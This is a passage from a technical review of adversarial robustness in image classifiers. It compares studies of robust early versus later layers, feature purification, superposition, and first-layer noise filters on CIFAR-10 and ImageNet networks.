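If robust early layers are sufficient, a network that has them should resist attacks even when its later layers are trained only on clean images. Bakiskan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 PGD steps at ε = 8/255. The table gives the results for their ResNet. Adversarial loss is the average loss under attack, and the control network had standard training in both its early and later layers.

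| Robust layers | Adversarial loss | Loss of standard control | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.1 | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| First convolution and stage 1 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 1.4% | 92.0% |
| First convolution and stages 1–2 | 10.7 | 57.1 | 12.5% | 89.5% |
| First convolution and stages 1–3 | 6.8 | 36.9 | 29.3% | 86.2% |
| All but the final linear layer | 2.3 | 40.7 | 45.1% | 84.9% |
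| All | 1.6 | 38.1 | 48.4% | 84.0% |

A robust first convolution and first stage cut the loss almost in half, but the network still misclassifies nearly every attacked picture. Freezing only a robust first convolution and its batch normalisation does not help, as the loss is 36.1, against 35.9 for the control, and robust accuracy is zero.

The stages rank in opposite order by loss and by accuracy. Making the first convolution and stage 1 robust lowers the loss by 18.3 but adds only 1.4 points of accuracy, while making stage 3 robust lowers the loss by 3.9 and adds 16.9 points.

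Bakiskan's group prefers the loss when accuracy is close to zero, with some reason. If there are two possible labels, a network is wrong whether it gives the true one a probability of 49% or 1%. Both errors lower accuracy equally, but the loss is 0.7 for the first and 4.6 for the second. So the robust first stage does make the network less confident in its wrong answers.

But the loss also depends on the scale of the class scores. Halving all the scores would roughly halve a loss of 38 without changing any predicted label. Some of the improvement in the table could come from later layers that are less confident on all pictures, including clean ones, where the loss rose from 0.19 to 0.29 with a robust first stage.

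The adversarial loss falls nearly exponentially as more layers become robust, which Bakiskan and colleagues take as a sign that the first few layers play a major role. We would also expect an exponential curve if every layer contributed equally, each removing the same fraction of the remaining excess loss. In the ResNet, the gap between the hybrid's loss and that of a matched, fully adversarially trained control starts at 36.4 and falls to 18.0 with one robust stage, 9.0 with two and 4.6 with three, so each stage roughly halves the gap. In the VGG, the first three stages remove 57%, 46% and 54% of the remaining gap.

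When the loss is this high, it is close to the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the right class's. Each stage therefore roughly halves that margin, and stage 1 removes the most in absolute terms only because it is counted first. This fits the lower-amplification account, in which similar proportional reductions compound from stage to stage. The perturbation-to-signal ratio is better evidence that the early layers have a special role, because the group plotted it in decibels, which measure proportional change.

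Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) had run the same kind of experiment three years earlier in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*. They divided the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues into 17 blocks and retrained the last block on clean CIFAR-10 images, then the last two, and so on. The original network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Retraining only the final batch normalisation and linear layer raised this slightly, but accuracy dropped suddenly once they retrained more blocks. They found the same on CIFAR-100 and concluded that robustness comes mainly from robust deep features.

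The two studies agree that robustness mostly survives when only the final layer is trained on clean images, and disappears when most of the network is. Shafahi and colleagues tracked the accuracy from the last layer backwards, while Bakiskan's group tracked the loss from the first layer forwards. Each measure changes most at the end of the network where the group started, so neither curve shows whether the early or late layers contribute more to robustness.

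Deep robust features also partly protect a classifier for classes that the network never saw in adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a robust CIFAR-100 network and trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. It reached 72.1% clean and 17.7% robust accuracy, compared with 83.1% and 0.0% for a standard CIFAR-100 network. A robust ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 88.3% and 22.7% on CIFAR-10 with a smaller perturbation budget of 5/255. A ResNet-50 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself had 53.1% robust accuracy, so the transferred network lacks much of the possible robustness even though all its early layers are robust.

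Retraining the last layer isn't always harmless, either. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) describes retraining the linear classifier of ℓ2 adversarially trained networks on clean images from the original dataset. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell drastically, and both effects grew with the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. The difference from Shafahi's result may come from the norm and the budgets. Bakiskan's ResNet lies in between, losing three points compared with its control. Filtering can hardly explain a drop caused by retraining the last layer alone, since every layer that could filter is still in place. More likely, the robust network still computes some less robust features, and a classifier trained on clean images can rely on them.

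Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, found that robust early layers gave no protection when the later layers were trained on clean images. They used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 with 31 convolutional layers and tried nine split points, freezing between 8 and 28 robust layers. After they trained the remaining layers on clean images for 50 epochs, the networks had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. When they then trained those same layers adversarially, with the early layers still frozen, robust accuracy recovered to more than 42%, about as high as after normal adversarial training.

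This agrees with Bakiskan's 1.4% for shallow cuts, but the two studies conflict for deep cuts. Bakiskan's ResNet kept 31.9% robust accuracy when its last three main convolutions and its final layer were trained on clean images.

The attacks may explain the conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly used an attack that combined a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, which has an ℓ2 length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 picture. Only the robust front had been trained on noisy pictures. If the test included the noise, as the description of the attacker suggests, the noise alone could have caused errors in the new back. Running plain PGD on the same hybrids would show whether the noise explains the conflict.

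### Standard early layers with a robust back

The appendix tables of Bakiskan and colleagues show that a network whose first few layers had standard training can still resist perturbations, depending on how its later layers are trained. This contradicts the idea that those first few layers must be robust.

They froze the first convolution and its batch normalisation after standard training, then trained everything else adversarially. The ResNet reached 47.1% robust accuracy, against 47.9% for a control with a robust first convolution. The VGG reached 41.9%, against 42.7% for its control. These networks did almost as well without any thresholds or centre-weighted filters that adversarial training might put in the first convolution. Such filters may still be useful, but the later layers can evidently make up for their absence.

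With the whole first stage frozen as well, the ResNet still reached 43.1%, compared with 47.5% for its control. Its adversarial loss was 1.78, compared with the control's 1.74. The opposite hybrid, with a robust first stage and standard later layers, had reached only 1.4%.

The four-point difference between this hybrid and its control is too small to establish with PGD alone. In *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) report that an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 51.3% accuracy under 20 PGD steps but 44.6% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack might widen or close the four-point gap, but it is unlikely to lower 43.1% to anywhere near 1.4%.

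The VGG depended more on its first stage. With its first two convolutions frozen after standard training, its robust accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 42.8% for the control. But its adversarial loss was also lower, at 2.23 compared with 2.35. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a loss of 2.30, so a network with less confident predictions can have a lower loss while misclassifying more images.

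When more standard layers were frozen, robust accuracy dropped sharply. The ResNet scored 17.5% with two standard stages and 10.8%, about chance level, with one more standard convolution. Beyond that point, the later layers learned nothing. The VGG failed in the same way once its first four convolutions were standard.

Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation grows so much in the standard front that the back can't learn from the front's output. Suitable weights may still exist even though training didn't find them, and raising the budget gradually, as Allen-Zhu and Li did over their first ten epochs, might have helped. But robust accuracy had been falling steadily before the collapse, so the collapse is less likely to be an accident of training. On this evidence, a network can do without a robust first convolution and perhaps a robust first stage, but some layer before the end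 of the second stage has to resist the perturbation.

### Why the order of training matters

The same ResNet behaves very differently when its early layers are trained last. The table shows robust accuracy for all four hybrids, split at the same layers.

| Hybrid | Cut after first convolution | Cut after stage 1 | Cut after stage 2 | Cut after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust front frozen, back retrained on clean images | 0.0% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 29.3% |
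| Standard front frozen, back retrained adversarially | 47.1% | 43.1% | 17.5% | training failed |
| Robust back frozen, front retrained on clean images | 13.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Standard back frozen, front retrained adversarially | 9.3% | 13.6% | 29.8% | 45.8% |

A ResNet with a standard first stage and adversarially trained later stages has 43.1% robust accuracy if the later stages were trained last, but only 0.2% if the first stage was. When the later stages are trained last, they train on perturbations that the standard first stage has already amplified, so their weights adjust to them. When the first stage is retrained last, on clean images, its training doesn't penalize amplifying perturbations, and the frozen later stages were trained only on the smaller perturbations that the original first stage passed on.

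This explains why the studies seem to contradict each other. Siddiqui and Breuel report that retraining just the first two modules on clean CIFAR-10 images destroyed a network's robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. They infer that these modules differ most between standard and adversarially trained networks. Bakiskan's figures confirm the result, but it doesn't follow that robustness requires adversarially trained early layers. The 43.1% shows that a network built around standard early layers can be nearly as robust.

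The cut after stage 2 allows the fairest comparison of early and late layers, because the order of training can be held constant. When adversarial training came last, a robust front gave 29.8% and a robust back gave 17.5%. When clean training came last, the front gave 12.5% and the back 0.0%. The front did better both times, although it holds only about 6% of the weights in a ResNet of this size. This comparison doesn't rely on the loss, and it supports Bakiskan's conclusion that early layers matter more.

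A test on single layers supports the same conclusion. Bakiskan and colleagues froze all but one layer of an adversarially trained network, then reset that layer and retrained it on clean images. Robust accuracy stayed well above zero in most cases, so it is a usable measure. The table shows its average over the main convolutions in each stage.

| Layer retrained on clean images | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
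| First convolution | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| Another convolution in stage 1 | 18.9% | 2.1% |
| Stage 2 | 23.1% | 11.1% |
| Stage 3 | 28.2% | 20.8% |
| Stage 4 | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Stage 5 | – | 35.5% |
| Final linear layer | 45.1% | 38.6% |
| None | 48.4% | 42.5% |

In the ResNet, the average damage shrinks steadily from stage to stage. In the VGG, retraining the second convolution does the most damage, and the damage shrinks from there on. However, the test measures how much harm one badly trained layer does to layers that can't adapt to it. The ResNet loses 34 points here with a standard first convolution, but less than one point when the other layers can adapt to it during training.

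In the reverse test, a single adversarially trained layer never made a standard network robust. The ResNet's best accuracy under attack was 9.7%, with clean accuracy down to 16.9%, not much better than guessing.

Siddiqui and Breuel also tried resetting one layer of a ResNet-50 to random weights without retraining anything, repeating a 2019 test by Zhang, Bengio and Singer. On CIFAR-10, resetting an early layer tended to make a standard network considerably more robust. They take this as a sign that standard training creates the vulnerability in those layers. Cazenavette and colleagues similarly found that random spatial filters were harder to attack than learned ones. But a random layer also no longer matches the layers after it, which may make the class scores less sensitive to any change in the picture, not only adversarial ones. On ImageNet, resetting layers damaged the networks so much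 that Siddiqui and Breuel found the results hard to interpret.

### Adversarial retraining of the early layers alone

In practice, the sufficiency claim would mean that adversarially retraining only the early layers of a standard network can make it robust. Gowda and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, then resetting one or more of its four blocks and retraining them adversarially with the rest frozen. Retraining only the first block lowered both clean and robust accuracy, while retraining later blocks did less harm. They concluded that updating the early layers doesn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

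Bakiskan's ResNet shows how this result and Siddiqui and Breuel's can both arise, though they seem to contradict each other. When only the first convolution and stage 1 were retrained adversarially, with the later layers frozen after standard training, the network had 17.0% clean and 13.6% robust accuracy. Retraining stage 2 as well raised these to 52.0% and 29.8%, and adding stage 3 raised them to 78.6% and 45.8%. Retraining one stage is too little to adapt to the frozen later layers, but retraining three is nearly enough.

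Gowda and colleagues got their most stable results by retraining the second and third blocks together. During long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then declines, which is called robust overfitting. The resulting hybrid network largely avoided this decline and remained competitive. Its first block had standard training, so it is another network that doesn't need adversarial training in its earliest layers.

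Studies disagree about where the gains stop. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut between early and late layers through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer gave the largest single gain, and the gains flattened after about seven layers. In Bakiskan's ResNet, making the first seven main convolutions robust gave 26.7% robust accuracy when the later layers came from a standard network and were frozen, and 6.9% when the later layers were retrained on clean images. Both figures are far below the 48% of the fully adversarially trained network.

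The training recipes differ, since Siddiqui and Breuel mixed equal numbers of clean and perturbed pictures when they retrained adversarially on CIFAR-10, but the architecture may matter more. They used the same TorchVision ResNets on every dataset. These were designed for ImageNet and begin with a 7 × 7 convolution at stride 2, followed by max-pooling. After the first stage of the ResNet-18, each unit depends on a patch of 43 × 43 pixels, which is larger than a whole CIFAR-10 picture. In a ResNet that starts with a 3 × 3 filter at stride 1, a unit after seven convolutions depends on only 17 × 17 pixels. The first seven layers of their network could therefore respond to the shape of an entire object, so robustness gained there doesn't necessarily come from low-level features.

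Siddiqui and Breuel's ImageNet results fit this reading, since the middle modules also played a dominant role there. After the first stage of a ResNet-50, a unit depends on a patch of 35 × 35 pixels, less than a sixth as wide as a 224-pixel picture. The later modules also mattered more on Imagenette, whose pictures are the same size, than on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that larger objects require units that take in more of the picture, and that the first modules may have too few weights for ImageNet. Picture size wasn't the only difference, because the ImageNet experiment used a single attack step in training and a budget of 4/255.

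### Necessary and sufficient

To check whether some mixture of early and late modules might work as well, Siddiqui and Breuel trained every combination of modules in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each module, they compared the median robust accuracy of the combinations that included it with the median of those that didn't. The initial modules were the ones that made a difference to the median. However, a median describes only the typical combination, so this result doesn't show that adversarially trained early layers are necessary for robustness. A single robust network with standard early layers would refute that claim, and Bakiskan's ResNet with a standard first stage comes close to being one.

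The claim that robust early layers are necessary holds up better when "early" includes the first two stages. No study here obtained good robustness by combining two standard-trained early stages with robust later ones. The network may therefore need a robust second stage, or it may need at least one robust stage out of the first two. Freezing only stage 2 after standard training and retraining everything else adversarially would distinguish these possibilities.

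Whether robust early layers are enough to make a network robust depends on what is done with the later layers. When the layers after two robust stages were trained on clean images, Bakiskan's ResNet had 12.5% robust accuracy. The ResNet-34 of Allen-Zhu and Li had none, wherever the split between robust and clean-trained layers fell. The strongest evidence that robust early layers can be enough is the hybrid in which three stages were adversarially retrained while stage 4 and the final layer stayed frozen at their standard weights. It reached 45.8%, close to its control's 47.4%, even though the frozen layers hold about three quarters of the weights. But the layers before stage 4 include 13 of the network's 17 main convolutions, so "early" is a loose description of them.

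When stage 4 instead learned from clean images behind three robust stages, robust accuracy was only 29.3%. A frozen stage 4 uses a fixed set of features, which the first three stages can learn to keep stable under attack. But when a new stage 4 is trained on clean images, it can learn to use any features that help on those images, including ones an attacker can still change. The first three stages had therefore not removed the perturbation, since otherwise it would hardly matter how stage 4 learned.

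## What adversarial training changes in the deeper layers

If a perturbation still reaches stage 4 after three robust stages, adversarial training must also change how the later layers respond to it. Gavrikov and Keuper's second peak of filter change, in the last fifth of the network, also suggests this. Under the account based on different features, the later layers change because the network relies at every depth on features that small perturbations can't alter. But that account doesn't specify whether the weights change to drop vulnerable features or to repair them.

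### Feature purification in a two-layer network

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that adversarial training mostly repairs what a standard network learns. In their account, each unit of a standard network learns a useful feature mixed with small amounts of many others, and adversarial training removes those small amounts. They call this feature purification and proved it for a two-layer network trained on a simple kind of data.

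The data follow a sparse coding model. There are d patterns, M₁ to M_d, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Every input is a sum of a few patterns plus noise ξ:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \xi$$

Only about k of the d coefficients are non-zero, where k is somewhat below √d. Each non-zero coefficient has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of Σ w*ⱼzⱼ, and the weights w*ⱼ are all of similar size, so no single pattern determines the label.

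A linear classifier could compute that sum directly, but an attacker could then change all d coefficients slightly and let the changes add up. A cut-off prevents this, as it did for MNIST pixels, except that here it applies to patterns. The robust solution has one unit per pattern:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} w^*_j\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle M_j,x\rangle - b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\langle M_j,x\rangle - b)\big], \qquad b \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

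The product ⟨Mⱼ, x⟩ recovers the coefficient zⱼ plus some noise, and the unit outputs zero unless the pattern is clearly present.

Standard training gets close to this solution. By chance, the random starting weights of some units are slightly better aligned with one pattern than with the rest, and gradient descent widens that lead until the unit responds mainly to that pattern. But each training step also adds a little of whatever direction correlates with the label on average, which is the weighted sum of all the patterns. Up to scale, a typical unit ends up with the weights

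$$w \approx M_j + v, \qquad v = \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}$$

where Θ(k/d) means "about k/d, up to a constant". The extra part v is the dense mixture. It contains every other pattern, each in a tiny amount.

An invented example shows why such tiny amounts matter. Suppose there are a million patterns, all with w*ⱼ = 1, and each input contains 400 of them with coefficients of +0.05 or −0.05, so that its length is 1. With a cut-off of 0.025, each of the 400 active units contributes +0.025 or −0.025, and the total is typically about 0.5 in magnitude. Each unit's mixture has a weight of 0.0004 on every other pattern. On a clean input, the mixture adds about 0.0004 to an active unit, which is negligible next to the 0.05 from the unit's own pattern.

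Suppose the total is +0.5 and the attacker lowers all million coefficients by 0.00001. The perturbation's length is 0.01, or 1% of the input's. The mixture in each unit sums these changes to −0.004. All 400 active units shift in the same direction, so the total falls by 1.6 and the label flips.

Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would lower the total by only 0.004. An attacker who concentrated on the 400 patterns that are present would lower it more, but still by only 0.2. Activating a silent unit would take a change of 0.025 along its pattern, which is more than the whole perturbation budget.

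Clean inputs barely activate the mixtures, so standard training does not penalise them. The dense direction is unusually strong in adversarial examples, so the mixtures raise the loss and gradient descent shrinks them.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that in this setting, standard training gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data and extremely long training, so overfitting isn't the cause. A robust network would minimise the standard training objective just as well, but gradient descent doesn't reach one. They also proved that further training on single-step gradient attacks makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, while changing only a vanishing share of the weights.

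These results hold in the limit of large d, and both halves are guaranteed only for a narrow range of lengths, from 1/k^(0.5+10c) to 1/k^(0.5+c), where c is a small constant. The proof also assumes that only the first layer's weights are trained, that the cut-off rises on a fixed schedule, and that adversarial training starts from a network that has finished standard training. The starting point may not matter much in practice. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 46.0% starting from weights produced by standard training and 45.7% starting from random ones.

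### Purification beyond the first layer

No theorem covers networks with more layers. For these, Allen-Zhu and Li rely on pictures and on a comparison of weights.

The filters in an AlexNet's first layer are small colour images, so they are easy to inspect, and after adversarial training they look like cleaner versions of the originals. To study deeper layers one at a time, the pair used the ResNet-34 from their frozen-layer test and examined the first unfrozen layer each time. They used absolute cosine similarity to compare each unit's weights after clean retraining with its weights after the adversarial phase that followed.

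According to their principle, most units' weights before and after the adversarial phase should have a high similarity, such as 0.8, but their similarity to the random starting weights should be no more than about 0.2. They report that both networks fit this prediction. The high similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because adversarial training started from the standard weights. They also stopped it as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because longer training might have changed individual units too much. The test shows that a moderate change to the standard weights can be enough to reach that accuracy, but not that adversarial training from scratch arrives at nearly the same weights. Even at a similarity of 0.8, a unit can gain a new component three quarters as long as the part it keeps.

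Starting from a random image, Allen-Zhu and Li took 2,000 gradient steps to increase the response of one unit. The resulting images mostly looked like noise for the standard version of a layer, while many from the adversarially trained version had recognisable shapes, such as a car. They repeated this at all nine split points.

Both versions shared the same frozen layers up to that point, so the difference must come from the layer under study. Even a late layer that follows only robust layers evidently learns weights that respond to noise-like patterns when it is trained on clean images. But the images don't measure how large the mixtures are, or how much robustness comes from removing them in any one layer.

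The pair also tested the perturbations themselves. If standard networks are vulnerable along dense mixtures, attacks on them should combine many patterns, while attacks on adversarially trained networks should combine few. The pair rebuilt both kinds of perturbation from the filters of robust networks, and those against standard networks needed more filters, as predicted.

### More features than dimensions

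The purification theory assumes as many dimensions as patterns, so the mixtures it describes don't come from a shortage of dimensions. A real layer may have to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles to each other.

Take a layer with two units and three features, whose directions are

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (0,\,1), \qquad v_3 = (0.71,\,0.71)$$

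The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. If feature 1 is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, the reading for feature 3 is still 0.71, a false reading called interference. A cut-off of 0.75 would suppress it, which works well as long as features 1 and 2 seldom occur together. An attacker who activates both raises the reading to 1.41, of which 0.66 gets past the cut-off. In a layer with hundreds of overlapping features, adding a little of each can have the same effect, much as with the dense mixtures.

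How the features are arranged matters as well as how many there are. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, treated each feature as the evidence for one class. In their linear model, the best ℓ2 attack from class s to class t changes the input for class i in proportion to

$$v_i\cdot(v_t - v_s)$$

For an attack from class 1 to class 2, this value is 0 for class 3 in the layout above, so the attacker does not change the third input. If v₃ is instead (0.71, −0.71), the layout still fits three features into two dimensions, but the value is −1.41. The attacker can then use the third input as well, and the same budget moves the margin between classes 1 and 2 about 41% further.

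Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes that a small network had to fit into a two-unit layer. Robust accuracy was 98.7% with two classes, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. They leave the effect of adversarial training to future work.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

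If overlapping features cause vulnerability, adversarial training might be expected to reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

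The model packs more features into its 20 hidden units when each feature is active less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models, varying how often each feature was active from 10% to 100% of inputs. Vulnerability to a one-step ℓ2 attack rose with the number of features per hidden unit, except for a dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs.

Models trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, with perturbations a tenth as long as the input, packed in fewer features than standard models at the same level of activity and had about half as much interference. Many were also more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of features had changed too.

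Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed per activation, the approximation was better for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, and write that they can't think of another change that would have the same effect. But adversarial training might also make a network discard detail from the image. Its activations could then vary in fewer directions and be easier to approximate, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

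A different measure gives a more complicated picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but they looked at how evenly a layer uses the dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions. On toy models whose superposition was known, the measure correlated with the true value at 0.94.

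Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower F, depending on how hard the task is relative to the network's size. When small networks distinguished two classes of digits or clothing, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes.

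In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features by up to half in the first convolution and stage 1, left it about the same in the middle, and increased it up to fourfold in stages 3 and 4. In a version with a quarter of the channels, the increase in the later stages disappeared and the reduction in the early layers was smaller.

This result and the ImageNet result may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. A thousand classes are a heavy load for a ResNet-18, and Bereska and colleagues would expect fewer features under heavy load. The measures also differ. F counts features but doesn't measure the angles between them, so a fourfold rise forces more overlap only if the layer ends up with more effective features than channels. Bereska and colleagues warn that the values of F depend on how the autoencoder is trained and are best used for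 comparisons. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the results conflict.

### Dropped features

In the single-author preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposes that adversarially trained models have less superposition because they drop non-robust features entirely. Elimadi uses the same toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counts a feature as dropped if its column of W has a length below 0.01. At all four activity levels tested, the adversarially trained models dropped more features than the standard ones.

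To find out which features the models dropped, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features, labelled robust, by 6 and the values of the other 70, labelled non-robust, by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features every time. The standard models dropped none at the two lowest activity levels.

The split is clean largely because of the design. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, an input contains about three strong features with values near 5.7, so its length is roughly 9 or 10. The attack may be a tenth of that, about 0.9, which is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take. A feature that weak is hopeless to reconstruct under attack, and ignoring it adds almost no error. In image classification, by contrast, the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues matter because they help to predict the label, and this model has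 no labels. Elimadi acknowledges that the labelling is an approximation. He also chose the range of activity levels because the adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features there, so the results don't show how general the effect is.

Dropping features and purifying them would change the weights differently. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training to keep nearly every learned feature and remove a small part of each, whereas in the toy model whole columns of weights shrink to almost nothing. Both could happen in one network, since a layer with too little capacity may have to drop features, while one with spare capacity may only need to purify them. That would fit the dependence on size that Bereska and colleagues found, but it wouldn't explain why large networks gain features.

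### Telling purification from filtering

The purification and early-filtering explanations can both be true. Once a first-layer filter loses its dense mixture, it no longer responds to perturbations along that mixture, so less of each perturbation reaches the second layer. If purification happened only in the first layer, it would be just one way to filter perturbations early. The fall in effective features near the input of the ResNet-18 could be a sign of this. Bereska and colleagues raise the possibility that small perturbations exploit low-level features most easily, so the early layers have to shed those features.

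The toy models can't show where in a deep network any of this happens, because they have a single hidden layer and features can interfere only there.

Gorton and Lewis provide the closest thing to a layer-by-layer record. They counted how many dictionary features were active in a ResNet-18 for 100,000 clean images and for PGD attacks.

| Layer | Active features, clean | Active features, PGD | Ratio |
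|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

Most of the additional features appear in the last stage. A single-step attack raised the count there by only 2%, so the larger increase seems to require an attack that adjusts over several steps. However, Gorton and Lewis don't say which of their four networks the counts come from. The layer widths they give, 256 to 2,048 channels, also match a ResNet-50 rather than a standard ResNet-18, whose stages have 64 to 512. The table doesn't give separate counts for a standard and an adversarially trained network, so it can't show which stages adversarial training affects.

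An attack that starts in the middle of the network would distinguish the accounts better. Researchers could train two backs for a frozen robust front, one on clean images and one adversarially, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. The attacker would then change the activations that leave the front instead of the pixels, with a budget of, say, 5% of their norm. Both backs receive the same activations, so differences in scale can't distort the comparison.

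If the front filters out nearly all of a pixel perturbation, the adversarially trained back received almost no perturbation during training and should fail about as easily as the other back. If the back also purifies, the adversarially trained one should be much more robust. The pair's results under pixel attacks favour purification in the back, but the added noise makes those results uncertain.

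The back could also be more resistant because it amplifies everything less. One could test this by comparing how strongly each back responds to a dense perturbation and to a single feature. Lower amplification would reduce both responses, while purification should reduce the response to the dense perturbation and leave the response to the single feature almost unchanged. In the example with a million patterns, removing the mixture cuts a unit's response to the dense direction from 0.4 to 0.001 per unit of length, while its response to its own pattern stays at 1.

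## Building a noise filter into the first layer

If filtering near the input were enough, a network with a good filter built into its first layer would resist attacks without adversarial training. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, built such a filter into several standard networks and trained them only on clean images.

### Three changes to the first layer

The ordinary ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 begins with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. Suresh's version begins with 256 filters of 15 × 15 pixels, followed by max-pooling over 5 × 5 windows at stride 1.

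The larger filters can average over 225 pixels instead of nine. With equal weights, that would cut independent pixel noise to a fifteenth of its size, compared with a third for a 3 × 3 filter. But the network learns these weights from clean images, and they need not be equal.

Max-pooling outputs only the largest value in each window. If the largest of 25 values is 1.0 and the next largest is 0.8, raising any of the other 24 by less than 0.2 has no effect on the output. But an attacker can still change the 1.0, and that change passes through in full. At stride 1 the windows overlap, so one activation can be the maximum of up to 25 windows, and a change to it appears in the output of each.

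The extra filters don't remove noise. Suresh and colleagues added them because pooling discards detail, and more channels help to retain it.

The changes extend beyond the first layer. The next block has to take in 256 channels instead of 16. In VGG-16, the group also replaced the five pooling layers spread through the network with a single one after the first convolution, so the later layers work at different resolutions than in the ordinary network.

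### A measure of the remaining noise

Suresh and colleagues measured the filter's effect with a modified peak signal-to-noise ratio (mPSNR). For picture xᵢ with perturbation δᵢ, let h be the n activations at some point in the network. Then

$$r_i = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j(x_i+\delta_i)-h_j(x_i)\big)^2}}{\mathrm{peak}(x_i)}, \qquad \mathrm{mPSNR} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i}$$

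where peak(xᵢ) is the brightest value in each colour channel of the picture, averaged over the channels, and N is the number of pictures. A higher mPSNR means less noise. In the pixels, a perturbation that moves every value by 1/255 gives an mPSNR of 255 if the peak is 1, and 153 if the peak is 0.6.

Unlike the perturbation-to-signal ratio, the mPSNR always divides by the peak of the input picture, even when it measures noise deeper in the network. It therefore depends on how the layers are scaled.

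The table shows the mPSNR after the first residual block of ResNet-20 for every combination of the three changes. PGD took 40 steps with a budget of 1/255.

| Changes to the first layer | mPSNR after first block | Accuracy under PGD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 27.2% | 91.3% |
| More filters | 24.2 | 29.9% | 91.2% |
| Larger filters | 59.1 | 45.5% | 85.7% |
| Max-pooling | 65.7 | 45.4% | 88.4% |
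| Larger and more filters | 29.8 | 40.1% | 86.6% |
| More filters and max-pooling | 61.8 | 49.9% | 89.7% |
| Larger filters and max-pooling | 78.2 | 51.7% | 81.0% |
| All three | 89.9 | 59.9% | 83.1% |

Ranking the eight networks by mPSNR gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.93. So the amount of noise near the input seems to matter here, even though it predicted accuracy poorly for the denoisers of Liao and colleagues.

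Suresh and colleagues found that adversarial noise grew less in the network with all three changes than in the ordinary one, which is a weaker result than their conclusion that the filter removes a significant amount of it. In the pixels, the mPSNR was 160 for the ordinary network and 152 for the modified one. Between the pixels and the end of the first block, the noise per value grew about sevenfold in the ordinary network and 1.7-fold in the modified one. The filter may have reduced the noise before the residual block enlarged it again, but they did not measure the noise at that point because the two networks have different numbers of channels there.

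### Robust accuracy with the filter

In the main experiments, all attacks had a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Each cell shows accuracy without the filter, then with it. EfficientNet is a family of compact convolutional networks.

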